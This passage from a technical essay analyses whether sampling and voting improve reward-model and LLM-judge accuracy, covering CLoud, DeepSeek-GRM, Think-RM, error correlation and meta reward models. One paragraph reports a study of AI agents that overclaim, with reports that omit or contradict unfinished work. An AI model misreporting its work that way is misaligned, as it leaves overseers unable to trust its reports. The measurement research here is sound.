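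Comparisons on the same questions are more precise than that, because a hard question is hard for both models and mostly cancels out. What matters is how often exactly one of the two gets a question right. If this happens on a share d of the questions, and the difference in accuracy is δ, the standard error of the difference is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{\frac{d-\delta^2}{n}}$$

The value of d is unknown here. On RewardBench, the error would be about 0.3 points if greedy decoding and voting disagreed in this way on 2% of pairs, 0.4 points at 5% and 0.7 points at 15%. If the other three benchmarks were equally precise, averaging all four would halve these errors. PPE and RMB differ from RewardBench in size and difficulty, so the halved figures give only the order of magnitude.

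CLoud's gain of 0.1 points over greedy decoding is then no more than noise, and so is the judge's loss of 0.2 unless its verdicts hardly ever changed. DeepSeek-GRM's published gain of 2.7 points is far too large to be due to chance. Its gain of 0.7 over greedy decoding is less certain, at two standard errors if d is 15% and three and a half if d is 5%.

The most important claim compares two gains, and the difference between them has a larger standard error than either gain alone. Suppose d is 5% for CLoud and 15% for DeepSeek-GRM, whose judgements evidently vary more. The standard errors of the two gains are then 0.2 and 0.35 points, which combine to about 0.4 for the difference. DeepSeek-GRM gains 2.4 points more than CLoud when the gains are measured from one sample, or about six standard errors. It gains 0.6 points more when they are measured from greedy decoding, or about 1.5 standard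 errors. The comparison is strong evidence that sampling affects DeepSeek-GRM more than CLoud, but weak evidence that a developer who already uses greedy decoding would gain more from voting with DeepSeek-GRM than with CLoud.

These estimates cover only the variation that comes from the choice of questions. Another training run of the same design, or another draw of the single sample behind each Voting@1 score, would add more.

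### A later comparison on video

*VideoRewardBench*, by Zhang and colleagues (a different group from the one behind GenRM-CoT), provides a partial check on the DeepSeek comparison. It sampled scalar, semi-scalar and generative models up to nine times each on 1,563 preference pairs about videos. It used existing models with different base models and training data, so it isn't a replication. Its only semi-scalar model was the 7-billion-parameter one from *MM-RLHF*, whose reward head learned from critiques that GPT-4o had expanded.

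When Zhang and colleagues added up this model's scores at temperature 1.0, its accuracy rose from 54.5% with one judgement to 56.5% with seven. Taking a majority vote over the same kind of judgement did not improve accuracy. A vote ignores the margin between the scores, so it loses the main advantage of a continuous reward. Studies that combine semi-scalar judgements by voting may therefore underestimate them. This problem doesn't apply to the rebuilt CLoud if its rewards were averaged, as the original's were.

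The baseline matters here too, but here greedy decoding makes the gain from sampling look larger. The *MM-RLHF* model scored 51.2% with greedy decoding, so one random critique was 3.3 points better than the most probable one, and seven were 5.3 points better. No reward-head model in the earlier papers gained nearly that much over greedy decoding. The result is suggestive at best. An accuracy of 54.5% on 1,563 pairs has a standard error of about 1.3 points, and the improvement from one judgement to seven is 2 points, or about 31 pairs. Zhang and colleagues sampled up to nine judgements but quote the score at seven, which may be the highest point of an uneven curve. The model is also barely better than guessing on these videos, and a gain from such a low level may not carry over to tasks that a reward model can do.

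Most of the generative models gained more than the semi-scalar model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 10.6 points when the number of judgements rose from one to nine, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained 5.5, and R1-Reward, a judge trained with reinforcement learning, gained 14.3. But Qwen2.5-VL-72B gained only 0.9, less than the semi-scalar model did. The ranges overlap, so the type of output alone doesn't determine the gain.

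The test procedure also favoured the generative models, because Zhang and colleagues reversed the order of the two answers in half of the samples to reduce position bias. Some of the improvement from repeated sampling therefore comes from reversing the order, which cancels that bias. The semi-scalar model scores each answer alone, so it has no position bias to cancel. R1-Reward's large gain probably also came partly from its low starting point, since its greedy accuracy was 39.0%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. With 21 samples, R1-Reward and the untrained model it was built on reached similar accuracy.

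At temperature 1.0, the generative judge LLaVA-Critic-72B repeated the pattern in the DeepSeek table. Its score rose with more samples but stayed below its greedy score throughout. At 0.5 it did better, and passed its greedy score with nine samples. A judge's score can therefore improve with more samples and still be lower than it would be without sampling. Zhang and colleagues also warn against setting the temperature too low. They attribute an earlier failure of voting on an image benchmark mainly to combining a temperature of 0.2 with a top-p of 0.2, which leaves very little variety among the samples.

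The use of a single temperature is therefore a limitation of the DeepSeek comparison. The two versions of CLoud that ran at a temperature of 0.5 gained almost nothing, while Yu and colleagues' version gained 0.9 points at 0.95 and the *MM-RLHF* model gained 2.0 points at 1.0. These four results also differ in base model, data and k, so they can't establish that temperature is the cause, and a higher temperature might have hurt DeepSeek-GRM more than it helped CLoud. Testing each model at its own best temperature would be fairer.

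### Ties in written scores

Text-only models can also gain from voting because it breaks ties, which has little to do with better judgement. *CE-RM* (2026) presents a small pointwise generative model that, like DeepSeek-GRM, writes its scores as text. These scores are coarse, so two answers often receive the same one. Averaging two or four sampled scores breaks many of these ties. The gains were clearest on three benchmarks that don't treat ties specially, including PPE Correctness, one of the four scores in the DeepSeek comparison.

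Summing eight scores could raise accuracy just by breaking ties. Suppose a model gives both answers the same score on 10% of pairs and picks between them by coin toss, which is right half the time. If the sum of eight scores separates the tied answers and ranks 70% of these pairs correctly, accuracy rises by 0.10 × (0.70 − 0.50), or two percentage points, even if no other verdict changes. At the same 70% rate, ties on 3.5% of pairs would be enough to produce the 0.7-point gain that DeepSeek-GRM achieved over greedy decoding.

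CLoud can't gain in this way, because its reward head almost never gives two responses the same score. Its first judgement already makes the fine distinctions that DeepSeek-GRM needs several samples to make. Some of the difference between their gains may therefore come from voting making up for the coarseness of whole-number scores. Reporting how often DeepSeek-GRM's scores tied at k = 1 and k = 8 would show how much.

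## Why do the gains from averaging stop?

Averaging removes the random part of a reward and leaves the systematic part. If a model scores the worse answer higher on average, extra judgements only make that mistake more consistent. Liu and colleagues think their rebuilt CLoud gained little because its rewards had hardly any random part to remove. The rewards didn't change much from one sample to the next, even though the critiques they were computed from did.

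They give no variance figures for this explanation, but their detailed scores fit it. PPE Correctness covers five datasets of checkable tasks. On four of them, CLoud's accuracy was the same to one decimal place with eight averaged critiques as with one greedy critique. On the fifth, MATH, it rose from 68.8% to 68.9%. Gains and losses on individual pairs could cancel out, but they would be unlikely to do so this closely on four datasets.

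### Noise and bias

Take a prompt with a right and a wrong answer, and let the score difference be the right answer's reward minus the wrong one's. Over many sampled critiques this difference has a mean δ and a standard deviation σ (no longer the logistic function, which earlier formulas also wrote as σ). Averaging k independent samples keeps the mean at δ and shrinks the standard deviation to σ/√k. If the average is roughly normally distributed, the right answer wins with probability

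$$P(\text{right}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{k}\,\delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. It equals 0.5 at z = 0, 0.84 at 1 and 0.98 at 2. When δ is positive, a larger k pushes the probability towards 1. When δ is negative, it pushes the probability towards 0.

Suppose δ is +0.1 on 70% of pairs and −0.1 on the other 30%. The accuracy of a noisy model and a stable one, in %, is then:

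| Judgements (k) | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.2 | 70.0 |
| 8 | 63.1 | 70.0 |
| 32 | 68.8 | 70.0 |
| No limit | 70.0 | 70.0 |

Both models have a ceiling of 70%, the share of pairs on which δ has the right sign. The stable model reaches it with one judgement. The noisy model gains 13.6 points from 32 judgements and still scores lower than the stable model with one. A large gain from averaging may therefore simply mean that single samples were bad, as with DeepSeek-GRM, where most of the published gain only restored the accuracy of greedy decoding. On the 30% of pairs with a negative δ, averaging lowers the noisy model's accuracy from 37% with one judgement to 3% with 32.

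Only the ratio of σ to δ matters, so a small variance isn't always negligible. In the reciprocal problem from the CLoud paper, the rewards of the two answers differed by 0.0176. If each reward had a standard deviation of 0.02, the standard deviation of their difference would be 0.028, and a single pair of critiques would rank the answers correctly only 73% of the time. Ranking a pair correctly 97.5% of the time takes about (1.96σ/δ)² judgements, which is 4 if σ equals δ and 35 if σ is three times δ.

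The formula gives a rough estimate of how noisy the models in the DeepSeek comparison were. If all pairs have the same ratio of noise to gap, and each model's accuracy with the most samples is its ceiling, then CLoud's 68.5% with one sample and 68.8% with eight imply that σ was about 0.4 times the gap. DeepSeek-GRM's 67.9% with one sample and 71.0% with 32 imply that σ was about 0.7 times the gap. By this estimate, CLoud's rewards were steadier, but by less than a factor of two. Real pairs differ in their ratios, and a mixture of many frozen pairs and a few unstable ones would produce the same accuracies, so the estimate can't replace a direct measurement.

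Some biases can be turned into noise. Liu and colleagues shuffle the answers before each DeepSeek-GRM sample, so a preference for the first answer no longer shifts δ in the same direction every time and mostly averages out. CLoud has no position bias to remove this way, and sampling more critiques doesn't remove its other biases.

### When averaging can beat a greedy critique

In the worked example, averaging only brings a noisy model up to its ceiling, but it can also correct a greedy judgement if the critiques differ in substance. Suppose a faulty answer gets a reward of 0.8 when the critique misses its error and 0.1 when the critique finds it, while a sound answer always gets 0.7. If 40% of sampled critiques find the error, the faulty answer averages 0.52 and loses. The greedy critique may well miss the error, and the faulty answer would then win by 0.8 to 0.7. A majority vote over many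 samples would also choose the faulty answer, because it scores higher in 60% of them.

A continuous reward is most useful when a minority of critiques can lower the reward enough to change the result. This works only if the reward head responds strongly to a critique that finds an error. However, a few false alarms can also give a good answer a low reward.

More judgements can raise accuracy at first and then lower it. Suppose that δ equals σ on 60% of pairs and −0.1σ on the other 40%. Accuracy is 68.9% with one judgement, 75.5% with four, 73.8% with 16 and 71.4% with 32, and it eventually falls to 60%. After a few judgements, the model is right on almost all of the first group, so further judgements add little there. On the second group, its accuracy starts just below 50% and slowly falls towards zero.

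Ankner and colleagues found a curve of this shape on longer reasoning problems, where accuracy fell after eight critiques. A slight bias towards the wrong answer would explain the fall, but with groups this small, it could also be chance.

### Token probabilities

Repeating a direct verifier adds nothing because it gives the same probability each time. A verifier that reasons first can give a different probability after each reasoning text, but these probabilities are often close to 0 or 1 because the text already contains a conclusion.

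Suppose the probability of "Yes" is 0.99 after six of eight verifications and 0.01 after the other two. The average is 0.745, almost the same as the share of verifications that ended in "Yes" (0.75). The continuous number therefore carries little more information than a written verdict. This problem differs from CLoud's because the rewards vary a great deal, so there is plenty of variation to average out.

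The variance of a yes-or-no verdict shows where the uncertainty has gone. If p_i is the probability after verification i and p̄ is the average, then

$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i(1-p_i) + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} (p_i-\bar p)^2$$

The first sum measures the uncertainty left at the final token once the text is written, and the second measures the disagreement between texts. In the example, the total is 0.190, of which 0.010 comes from the token and 0.180 from the disagreement. About 95% of the uncertainty therefore can't be seen in any single verification, even if its probability is read exactly. A direct verifier that outputs 0.745 shows all of its uncertainty in one pass.

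Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o choose between two answers from RewardBench. The standard deviation of its verdict averaged 0.065 when it answered immediately and 0.002 when it wrote an explanation first. The standard deviation of a two-way choice is √(p(1−p)), where p is the probability the model gives to one of the answers. This is still 0.1 when p is 0.99, so an average of 0.002 means that nearly all the probabilities were practically 0 or 1. When GPT-4o wrote an explanation first, using the probabilities instead of its choices raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, from 88.4% to 88.6%. Without an explanation, it raised accuracy by 0.8 points, from 89.7% to 90.5%.

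Saturation is not universal. For Llama-3.1-8B, the same average fell only from 0.318 to 0.215, and a standard deviation of 0.215 corresponds to a probability of about 0.95. The token still held useful information, and averaging probabilities over the two answer orders helped Llama a good deal. Since each judgement used only one explanation, these results show how much uncertainty the token loses but not how much repeated sampling would recover.

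### What a majority vote converges on

Majority voting has a similar limit, because with more samples the vote converges on the judge's most frequent choice, whether or not that choice is correct. If a judge picks the right answer on a particular pair with probability p, the majority of many independent samples is almost always right when p is above 0.5 and almost always wrong when it is below.

Wrong answers to mathematics problems tend to scatter, so the right answer can win a vote with 30% of the votes. Pairwise judging lacks this safeguard because there is only one wrong option, and every faulty line of reasoning adds a vote to it. Wrong answers don't always scatter in mathematics, though. *Calibrated Reasoning* found that on problems where none of 16 attempts was correct, the model kept generating the same incorrect solution.

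*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured how quickly such a vote settles. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compared 29 pairs of answers 50 times at temperature 1.0, with the answers in random order. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts disagreed with the majority for their pair. Each judge gave the same verdict all 50 times on about three pairs in ten, but disagreed with itself more than 20% of the time on eight of the 29. Eleven votes were enough to match the result of all 50 with 95% probability, though the least stable pairs needed 15.

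These numbers measure only stability. Yagubyan compared each judge with its own 50-vote verdict, not with a correct answer, so a consistently wrong judge would count as perfectly reliable. The sample of 29 pairs is also small, and both judges come from OpenAI. The result still gives developers a useful limit, because on tasks like these, votes beyond the first 11 to 15 would mostly repeat the verdict already reached.

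Averaging gains little when a judge gives nearly the same verdict every time. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged 774 runs in which an AI agent had left part of its task undone. It classified each run by whether the agent's report admitted this, omitted it or claimed the opposite. Eight repeated judgements were unanimous for 705 runs, and a single verdict matched the majority of the eight 97.7% of the time. A majority vote could therefore correct at most about 2% of single verdicts.

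A vote also discards the strength of a preference. An answer that wins 51 votes out of 100 gets the same result as one that wins 99. Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality, and when the judges scored the answers separately, the average gaps were 0.19 and 0.36 points on a 10-point scale. Yet the same judges often picked a clear winner when they compared the answers directly. Liu and colleagues also criticize majority voting because a judge that can't declare a tie has to prefer one answer even when it detects no difference. A developer can keep some information about the strength of a preference by recording the share of votes, but a share based on eight votes is coarse.

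### Errors that repeat

How much a vote can help depends on how often its members make the same mistakes. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of two judgements across many questions. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both judgements always fail on the same questions. The Kish formula, which comes from survey statistics, converts k correlated judgements into an equivalent number of independent ones:

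$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

As k grows, this number approaches 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.5, a hundred judgements are worth slightly less than two.

Most of the recent measurements concern panels of different models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested ten judges, built from five small open models with two prompts each, on 1,133 pairs from RewardBench 2. It also tested a panel of three frontier models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. The frontier models were far more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors were more alike. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

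In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge how the sentences in a pair relate, and took the majority label of 100 human annotators as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on less than one item. The panel scored 72.0%, barely above its best member's 71.8%. More elaborate ways of combining the votes, even with access to the correct labels, closed at most 11% of the gap between this panel and a hypothetical one with independent errors.

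Repeated samples from one model should share even more errors, since they have the same weights and prompt. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested this by sampling individual judges several times at temperature 0.7 on LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs designed to mislead judges. The table compares their correlations with those from the panels. The figures for five repeated samples and all the limits come from the Kish formula.

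| Judgements combined | k | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judgements | Limit as k grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten open-model judges (Hossain and colleagues) | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| Nine models (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Three frontier models (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Repeated samples, MiniMax models (Yang and colleagues) | 5 | 0.66–0.71 | 1.3–1.4 | 1.4–1.5 |
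| Repeated samples, Qwen3 models (Yang and colleagues) | 5 | 0.94–0.97 | 1.0 | 1.0–1.1 |

The rows come from different tests, and LLMBar's misleading pairs probably make errors more repeatable than ordinary pairs would. Hossain and colleagues also warn that the equivalent number measures statistical information and doesn't predict the accuracy of a majority vote. Even so, the differences are large, and for the Qwen3 judges the fifth sample added almost no information.

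Yang and colleagues predict the vote's accuracy by assuming that each question has its own probability of a correct verdict, drawn from a beta distribution. When errors are highly correlated, most of these probabilities are close to 0 or 1, so the judge gets a given question right nearly every time or wrong nearly every time. Under this model, a judge that is right 80% of the time and has an error correlation of 0.7 would reach only about 81% with unlimited votes. If its errors were independent, it would reach 94% with five votes. The model's predictions were always within two percentage points of the observed accuracy, whereas predictions that assumed independence had a median error of 7.8 points on LLMBar and 9.3 on PandaLM, a more ordinary set of comparisons.

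The smallest Qwen3 judge, with 1.7 billion parameters, scored 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. If its errors had been independent, five votes would have lowered its accuracy to about 43%, because combining votes makes a judge that is wrong more than half the time less accurate. Correlated errors prevented this drop, just as they keep better judges from gaining much.

All of these judges write a verdict and none has a reward head, so the results apply to semi-scalar models only by analogy, but the analogy is close. A wrong sign of δ limits an averaged reward in the same way that a probability below 0.5 limits a vote, and in both cases the share of such questions sets the ceiling.

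### Why might the reward hardly change?

Liu and colleagues' explanation leaves open why CLoud's rewards varied so little even though its critiques changed. The reward head may ignore the critique and score the answer directly. The critiques may make the same points in different words. Or the reward may be stable because the answer is clearly good or bad.

The training loss gives a reason to expect a head to discount critiques. If the score difference on a correctly ranked pair is always 1.5, the Bradley–Terry loss is 0.20. If the difference is instead 0.5 after half of the critiques and 2.5 after the other half, the mean is still 1.5 but the average loss rises to 0.28. This happens because the loss curves upwards, so variation around the same mean raises the average loss. Training therefore pushes the head to respond to a critique only as far as the critique helps to predict the label. If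 the critiques are unreliable, as CLoud's printed examples suggest, the head minimizes its loss by responding to them weakly.

The overall scores seem to support the idea that the rebuilt head ignored its critiques, because it scored only 0.1 points higher than the Bradley–Terry model, which reads none. The individual benchmarks give a different picture (accuracy in %, greedy decoding):

| Test | Bradley–Terry model | Rebuilt CLoud | Difference |
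|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 81.7 | 82.0 | +0.3 |
| PPE Preference | 68.3 | 67.1 | −1.2 |
| PPE Correctness | 66.7 | 62.4 | −4.3 |
| RMB | 57.9 | 63.4 | +5.5 |

On RMB's harmlessness pairs, CLoud scored 66.1% and the Bradley–Terry model 51.0%. On MBPP-Plus, a set of programming tasks, CLoud scored 59.0% and the Bradley–Terry model 68.8%. Liu and colleagues trained both scoring models from the same base model on the same preference data, so the critique is the main difference between them. Gaps of 10 to 15 points in opposite directions are hard to explain if the critiques had no effect on the rewards. It seems more likely that the critiques affected the rewards in much the same way in every sample. That would happen if they agreed in substance, or if the head responded to something they shared, such as a general tone of approval.

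The original CLoud also shows signs of using its critiques. Its accuracy fell when Ankner and colleagues trained the reward head on a stronger model's critiques, which should have made little difference if the head ignored critiques. This evidence is indirect, because the change also altered what the language head learned to write. CLoud's lead over a classic reward model is weaker evidence than it looks, since learning to write critiques could improve the shared trunk even if the reward head never used them.

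Justified confidence can explain at most part of why the gains stop. The rebuilt CLoud was wrong in about three cases out of ten, and if its rewards hardly vary, most of those errors recur in every sample. A stable reward can still reflect uncertainty, though. If the model gives two answers nearly equal rewards every time, the small gap may correctly reflect its inability to distinguish them, and averaging would add no information.

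Three tests would help to separate these explanations:

| Test | If the head ignores critiques | If critiques differ only in wording | If the confidence is justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the critique with one that reaches the opposite conclusion | Reward stays the same | Reward changes | Reward changes |
| Sample at a higher temperature | Reward stays the same | Reward varies more once the critiques make different points | Reward varies little while the critiques remain sensible |
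| Compare variance within and between answers | Little variance within any answer | Little variance within any answer | Little variance within correctly ranked answers, more within the others |

The swap is the most direct of the three tests because it changes the critique but not the answer. A developer could give the reward head a critique of a different answer, or edit one sentence of the original critique to add or remove a claim of an error. The edit is better, since a critique of a different answer may be so out of place that the mismatch itself affects the score. The main text of the CLoud paper includes no such test, and it is unclear whether anyone has run one on a model with a reward head.

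Raising the temperature would show whether the critiques are too alike. At a temperature of 0.5, which both Ankner and colleagues and Liu and colleagues used, a token with an 80% probability against a single alternative becomes 94% likely. Many of the choices that could lead to a different objection therefore almost never occur. The published CLoud results don't isolate this effect. Yagubyan varied the temperature for the two OpenAI judges and found that their verdicts became more consistent at zero but still changed occasionally. A useful test on CLoud would report both the variance of the reward and the accuracy, since a higher temperature may increase the variance just by making the critiques worse.

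Comparing the variances requires no new training, only sampling many critiques for each of many answers and dividing the variance between answers by the total variance. Yagubyan calculated a ratio of this kind, the intraclass correlation, for the judges' written scores. For a reward head, a ratio close to 1 would confirm that the critique hardly affects the reward, and would quantify the low variance that Liu and colleagues describe. Splitting the results by whether the model ranked the pair correctly would then show whether its stable rewards deserve more trust than its unstable ones.

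## What gains more from extra computation?

Once a judge repeats the same errors in every sample, more samples add little. Researchers have gained more by training a second model to discard poor judgements before the vote, and by letting the judge reason for longer in each judgement. Liu and colleagues found that, with 32 judgements, such a filter raised DeepSeek-GRM's gain over one greedy judgement from 1.1 to 2.9 points. In *Think-RM*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that one long judgement beat a majority vote of 16 short ones by 4.5 points on RewardBench, with a similar amount of text.

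### How DeepSeek-GRM scores answers

DeepSeek-GRM writes criteria that suit the prompt and weights each one, then critiques the answers and scores them from 1 to 10. Its instructions include four general criteria (following instructions, usefulness, detail and relevance) and a request to add its own. In one published example, a student asks for a review of behavioural neuroscience that explains ideas through metaphors. The model weights depth of metaphor and coverage of the subject at 30% each, and clarity and appeal at 20% each. It scores the two answers 8 and 9, which agrees with the preference label, while the Bradley–Terry model built on the same base ranks them in the opposite order.

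Liu and colleagues chose this design after a small experiment with criteria, which they call principles. They had GPT-4o write criteria and score the answers four times for each test example, and kept the criteria that led to a correct ranking. On RewardBench's Chat-Hard category, the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-27B scored 59.1% without criteria, 64.0% with its own criteria, and 68.0% with GPT-4o's filtered criteria. GPT-4o gained nothing from its own unfiltered criteria and 1.7 points from the filtered ones.

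The filter used the labels of the test examples, so the surviving criteria may have contained hints about the right answer. In a later result that avoids this problem, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 76.1% to 78.1% when it used criteria written by the trained DeepSeek-GRM, which had no access to the test labels.

### Training on correct verdicts

Training begins with fine-tuning on filtered judgements from DeepSeek-V2.5, an older and larger model, which judged each training example three times. Liu and colleagues dropped every judgement that failed to give the best answer the highest score, and every example that DeepSeek-V2.5 got right all three times, because it was too easy. They also sampled one judgement per example after telling the model which answer was best. The model sometimes took shortcuts in these hinted critiques, especially on reasoning tasks. Both kinds of judgement still helped,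 as the fine-tuned model's overall score fell from 68.8% to 68.0% without the hinted ones and to 67.4% without the unhinted ones.

The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes four judgements of each example, and each judgement earns

$$\hat r = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if the best answer gets a strictly higher score than every other} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the example has only one answer, the score has to match its label. The algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), compares each judgement with the others in its group:

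$$A_i = \frac{\hat r_i - \text{mean}(\hat r)}{\text{std}(\hat r)}$$

Training makes judgements with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If three of the four judgements are right, the mean is 0.5, so the wrong one is three times as far from the mean as each right one and has three times the weight. If all four are right or all four are wrong, they have no effect on training.

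Unlike CLoud's loss, this reward penalises a critique that leads to a wrong score. But it ignores the size of the gap between the two scores, so 9 and 8 earn as much as 9 and 2. It also treats a tie as a failure.

The table gives the overall score in % on the four benchmarks of the DeepSeek comparison.

| DeepSeek-GRM-27B | Greedy | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning only | 68.8 | 67.8 | 69.3 | – |
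| After reinforcement learning | 69.9 | 67.9 | 70.6 | 71.0 |
| Same, without written criteria | 67.5 | – | 68.0 | – |
| Same as the second row, with filtered judgements | – | – | 72.0 | 72.8 |

Reinforcement learning clearly improved the model's greedy judgement, but it is much less clear that it made extra votes more useful. Liu and colleagues conclude that their training makes the model gain more from voting, and the gain from eight votes over one random sample did grow, from 1.5 points after fine-tuning to 2.7 after reinforcement learning. But the gain over greedy decoding grew only from 0.5 to 0.7 points, a difference well within the likely error.

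The same caution applies to the criteria. Removing them lowers the greedy score by 2.4 points and the score with eight votes by 2.6. Eight votes add 0.7 points to the greedy score with criteria and 0.5 without, so a single greedy judgement already gets nearly all of the benefit of the criteria. There is no score for a single random sample without criteria, so the gain on that measure is unknown.

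### Summing whole-number scores

The sum of an answer's k scores can take 9k + 1 values, which is 73 at k = 8 and 289 at k = 32. In practice it takes fewer. If an answer always gets a 7 or an 8, the sum of 32 scores can take only 33 values.

A finer scale separates answers that one judgement leaves tied. In this invented case, A is the better answer:

| Judgement | Score of A | Score of B | Running totals |
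|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 and 8 |
| 2 | 8 | 7 | 16 and 15 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 23 and 22 |
| 4 | 9 | 7 | 32 and 29 |

After one judgement, A has an even chance of being chosen, because Liu and colleagues shuffle the answers and take the first one with the top score. A leads from the second judgement on, and the two tied judgements don't count against it.

A tie can also result from a mistake in the critique. One of the paper's examples asks for a JavaScript function that lists a number sequence, and only the second of two programs is correct. The first of three judgements attributes an error to both programs and gives each an 8. The other two identify the correct program and score it higher, 9 to 5 and 10 to 7, so the totals are 27 and 20. The later judgements added information about the code that a finer scale alone would not have supplied.

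A reward head, which hardly ever produces a tie, benefits only from this second effect.

Liu and colleagues also compare voting with using a larger model. On RewardBench, the 27-billion-parameter model scored 88.5% with 32 votes, about the same as the 88.4% that a 671-billion-parameter version scored with a single judgement. But the larger version was trained without reinforcement learning and on only 50,000 filtered judgements, so the comparison probably understates the benefit of a larger model.

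### Filtering judgements with a meta reward model

Summing gives a careless judgement as much weight as a careful one. Liu and colleagues therefore trained a meta reward model, also based on Gemma-2-27B, to recognise judgements that are likely to be right. It is a plain scalar model. It reads the prompt, the answers, and one complete judgement, and outputs a number m. Its training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -c\log\sigma(m) - (1-c)\log\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)$$

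where σ is the logistic function, and c is 1 if the judgement gave the best answer the strictly highest score and 0 if it did not. These labels come from the existing preference data, so nobody has to grade the critiques. The training judgements include the unhinted ones from the fine-tuning stage, both right and wrong, and new ones from DeepSeek-GRM itself. The new ones make the training material resemble what the filter will see in use, the same concern that led Ankner and colleagues to train CLoud's reward head on self-generated critiques.

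In use, the system samples k judgements, keeps the half with the highest m, and sums their scores. In the JavaScript example, the mistaken judgement gets −15.8 and the other two get 1.3 and 1.7. The logistic function converts these values to probabilities of practically zero, 79% and 84%.

With this filter, DeepSeek-GRM reached 72.0% at k = 8 and 72.8% at k = 32. Plain voting had improved on the greedy score by 0.7 points at k = 8 and 1.1 at k = 32, and the filter added a further 1.4 and 1.8 points, more than voting had.

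Part of this gain comes from adding a scalar reward model to the system. The meta model sees the answers as well as the critiques, and can learn to recognise the better answer directly. The share of judgements it keeps shows how much this matters (accuracy in %):

| Model | RewardBench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry scalar model | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
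| DeepSeek-GRM, all 32 judgements | 88.5 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 69.7 | 71.0 |
| Best 16 of 32 | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |
| Best 8 of 32 | 89.7 | 67.2 | 64.7 | 69.1 | 72.7 |
| Best 1 of 32 | 88.5 | 67.1 | 65.2 | 65.2 | 71.5 |

If the 32 judgements include some in favour of each answer, keeping only the best one means the meta model determines the winner. As the filter gets stricter, the results move towards those of the scalar model, with higher accuracy on PPE Correctness and lower accuracy on RMB. Keeping half the judgements gives the best overall score, perhaps because it combines two models with different weaknesses.

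The filter does more than a scalar model would, though. About two thirds of its gain on PPE Correctness at k = 32 comes from IFEval, a set of prompts with checkable instructions. Accuracy there rose from 61.0% to 70.4%, above the Bradley–Terry model's 66.0%. Verifying a critique that states which instruction an answer broke may be easier than judging the answer from scratch. To separate the two effects, one could add the Bradley–Terry model's scores to DeepSeek-GRM's votes and see how much of the 1.8 points this recovers.

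### One long judgement or many short ones

On checkable tasks, DeepSeek-GRM's main problem is that it can't work out the right answer. With greedy decoding, it scored 59.8% on PPE Correctness. Thirty-two votes raised this to 60.4%, whereas showing the model a correct reference answer raised it to 91.6%. With a longer judgement, a model can solve the problem itself before it compares the answers.

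Liu and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1, a general model that reasons at length, on 300 RewardBench examples. It scored higher than DeepSeek-GRM-27B on Reasoning (95.6% vs. 83.8%) but lower on Safety (73.3% vs. 88.0%). Overall it scored 84.9%, about a point lower than DeepSeek-GRM, but that difference isn't meaningful on so few examples. R1 had no special training as a judge, so this test can't show what long reasoning would do for a reward model.

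Hong and colleagues made a more controlled comparison by training every model from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same 6,000 preference pairs. For the long-reasoning model, Think-RM, they had QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, judge each pair ten times. They trained Think-RM on the longest judgement that reached the right verdict, then applied reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. They trained two other models to write short explanations, one from human annotators' explanations and the other from the summaries that QwQ-32B writes after its reasoning. The table gives accuracy in % and average output length in tokens.

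| Model | Judgements | RewardBench | Tokens | RM-Bench | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, human explanations | 1 | 80.8 | 113 | 67.8 | 102 |
| Short, human explanations | 16 | 81.8 | 1,597 | 68.1 | 1,535 |
| Short, QwQ explanations | 1 | 78.3 | 453 | 67.5 | 401 |
| Short, QwQ explanations | 16 | 79.3 | 6,767 | 68.6 | 6,341 |
| Think-RM, fine-tuning only | 1 | 85.4 | 2,267 | 75.2 | 3,229 |
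| Think-RM | 1 | 86.4 | 1,423 | 75.1 | 1,799 |

RM-Bench tests whether a reward model notices small errors and ignores differences in style. Voting over 16 judgements added at most about one point on either benchmark. Think-RM scored 4.5 and 7.0 points higher, using roughly as many tokens as 16 short judgements in the style of the human explanations and less than a third as many as 16 in QwQ's style. In RM-Bench's mathematics section, Think-RM scored 72.3%, while neither vote exceeded 60.4%. In RewardBench's Safety category, it scored about a point below the vote with human-style explanations, so the extra reasoning helps mainly on problems that have to be worked out.

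Think-RM already had nearly all of its lead on these two benchmarks after fine-tuning, so reinforcement learning, which the short models lacked, explains little of the gap. Reinforcement learning mainly shortened Think-RM's judgements there, by 37% on RewardBench and 44% on RM-Bench. It improved the score more on HelpSteer2, the dataset that supplied the training pairs, from 74.9% to 81.5% on held-out pairs. The short model with human explanations scored 81.0% on those pairs without reinforcement learning, so long reasoning has no clear advantage on data similar to the training pairs.

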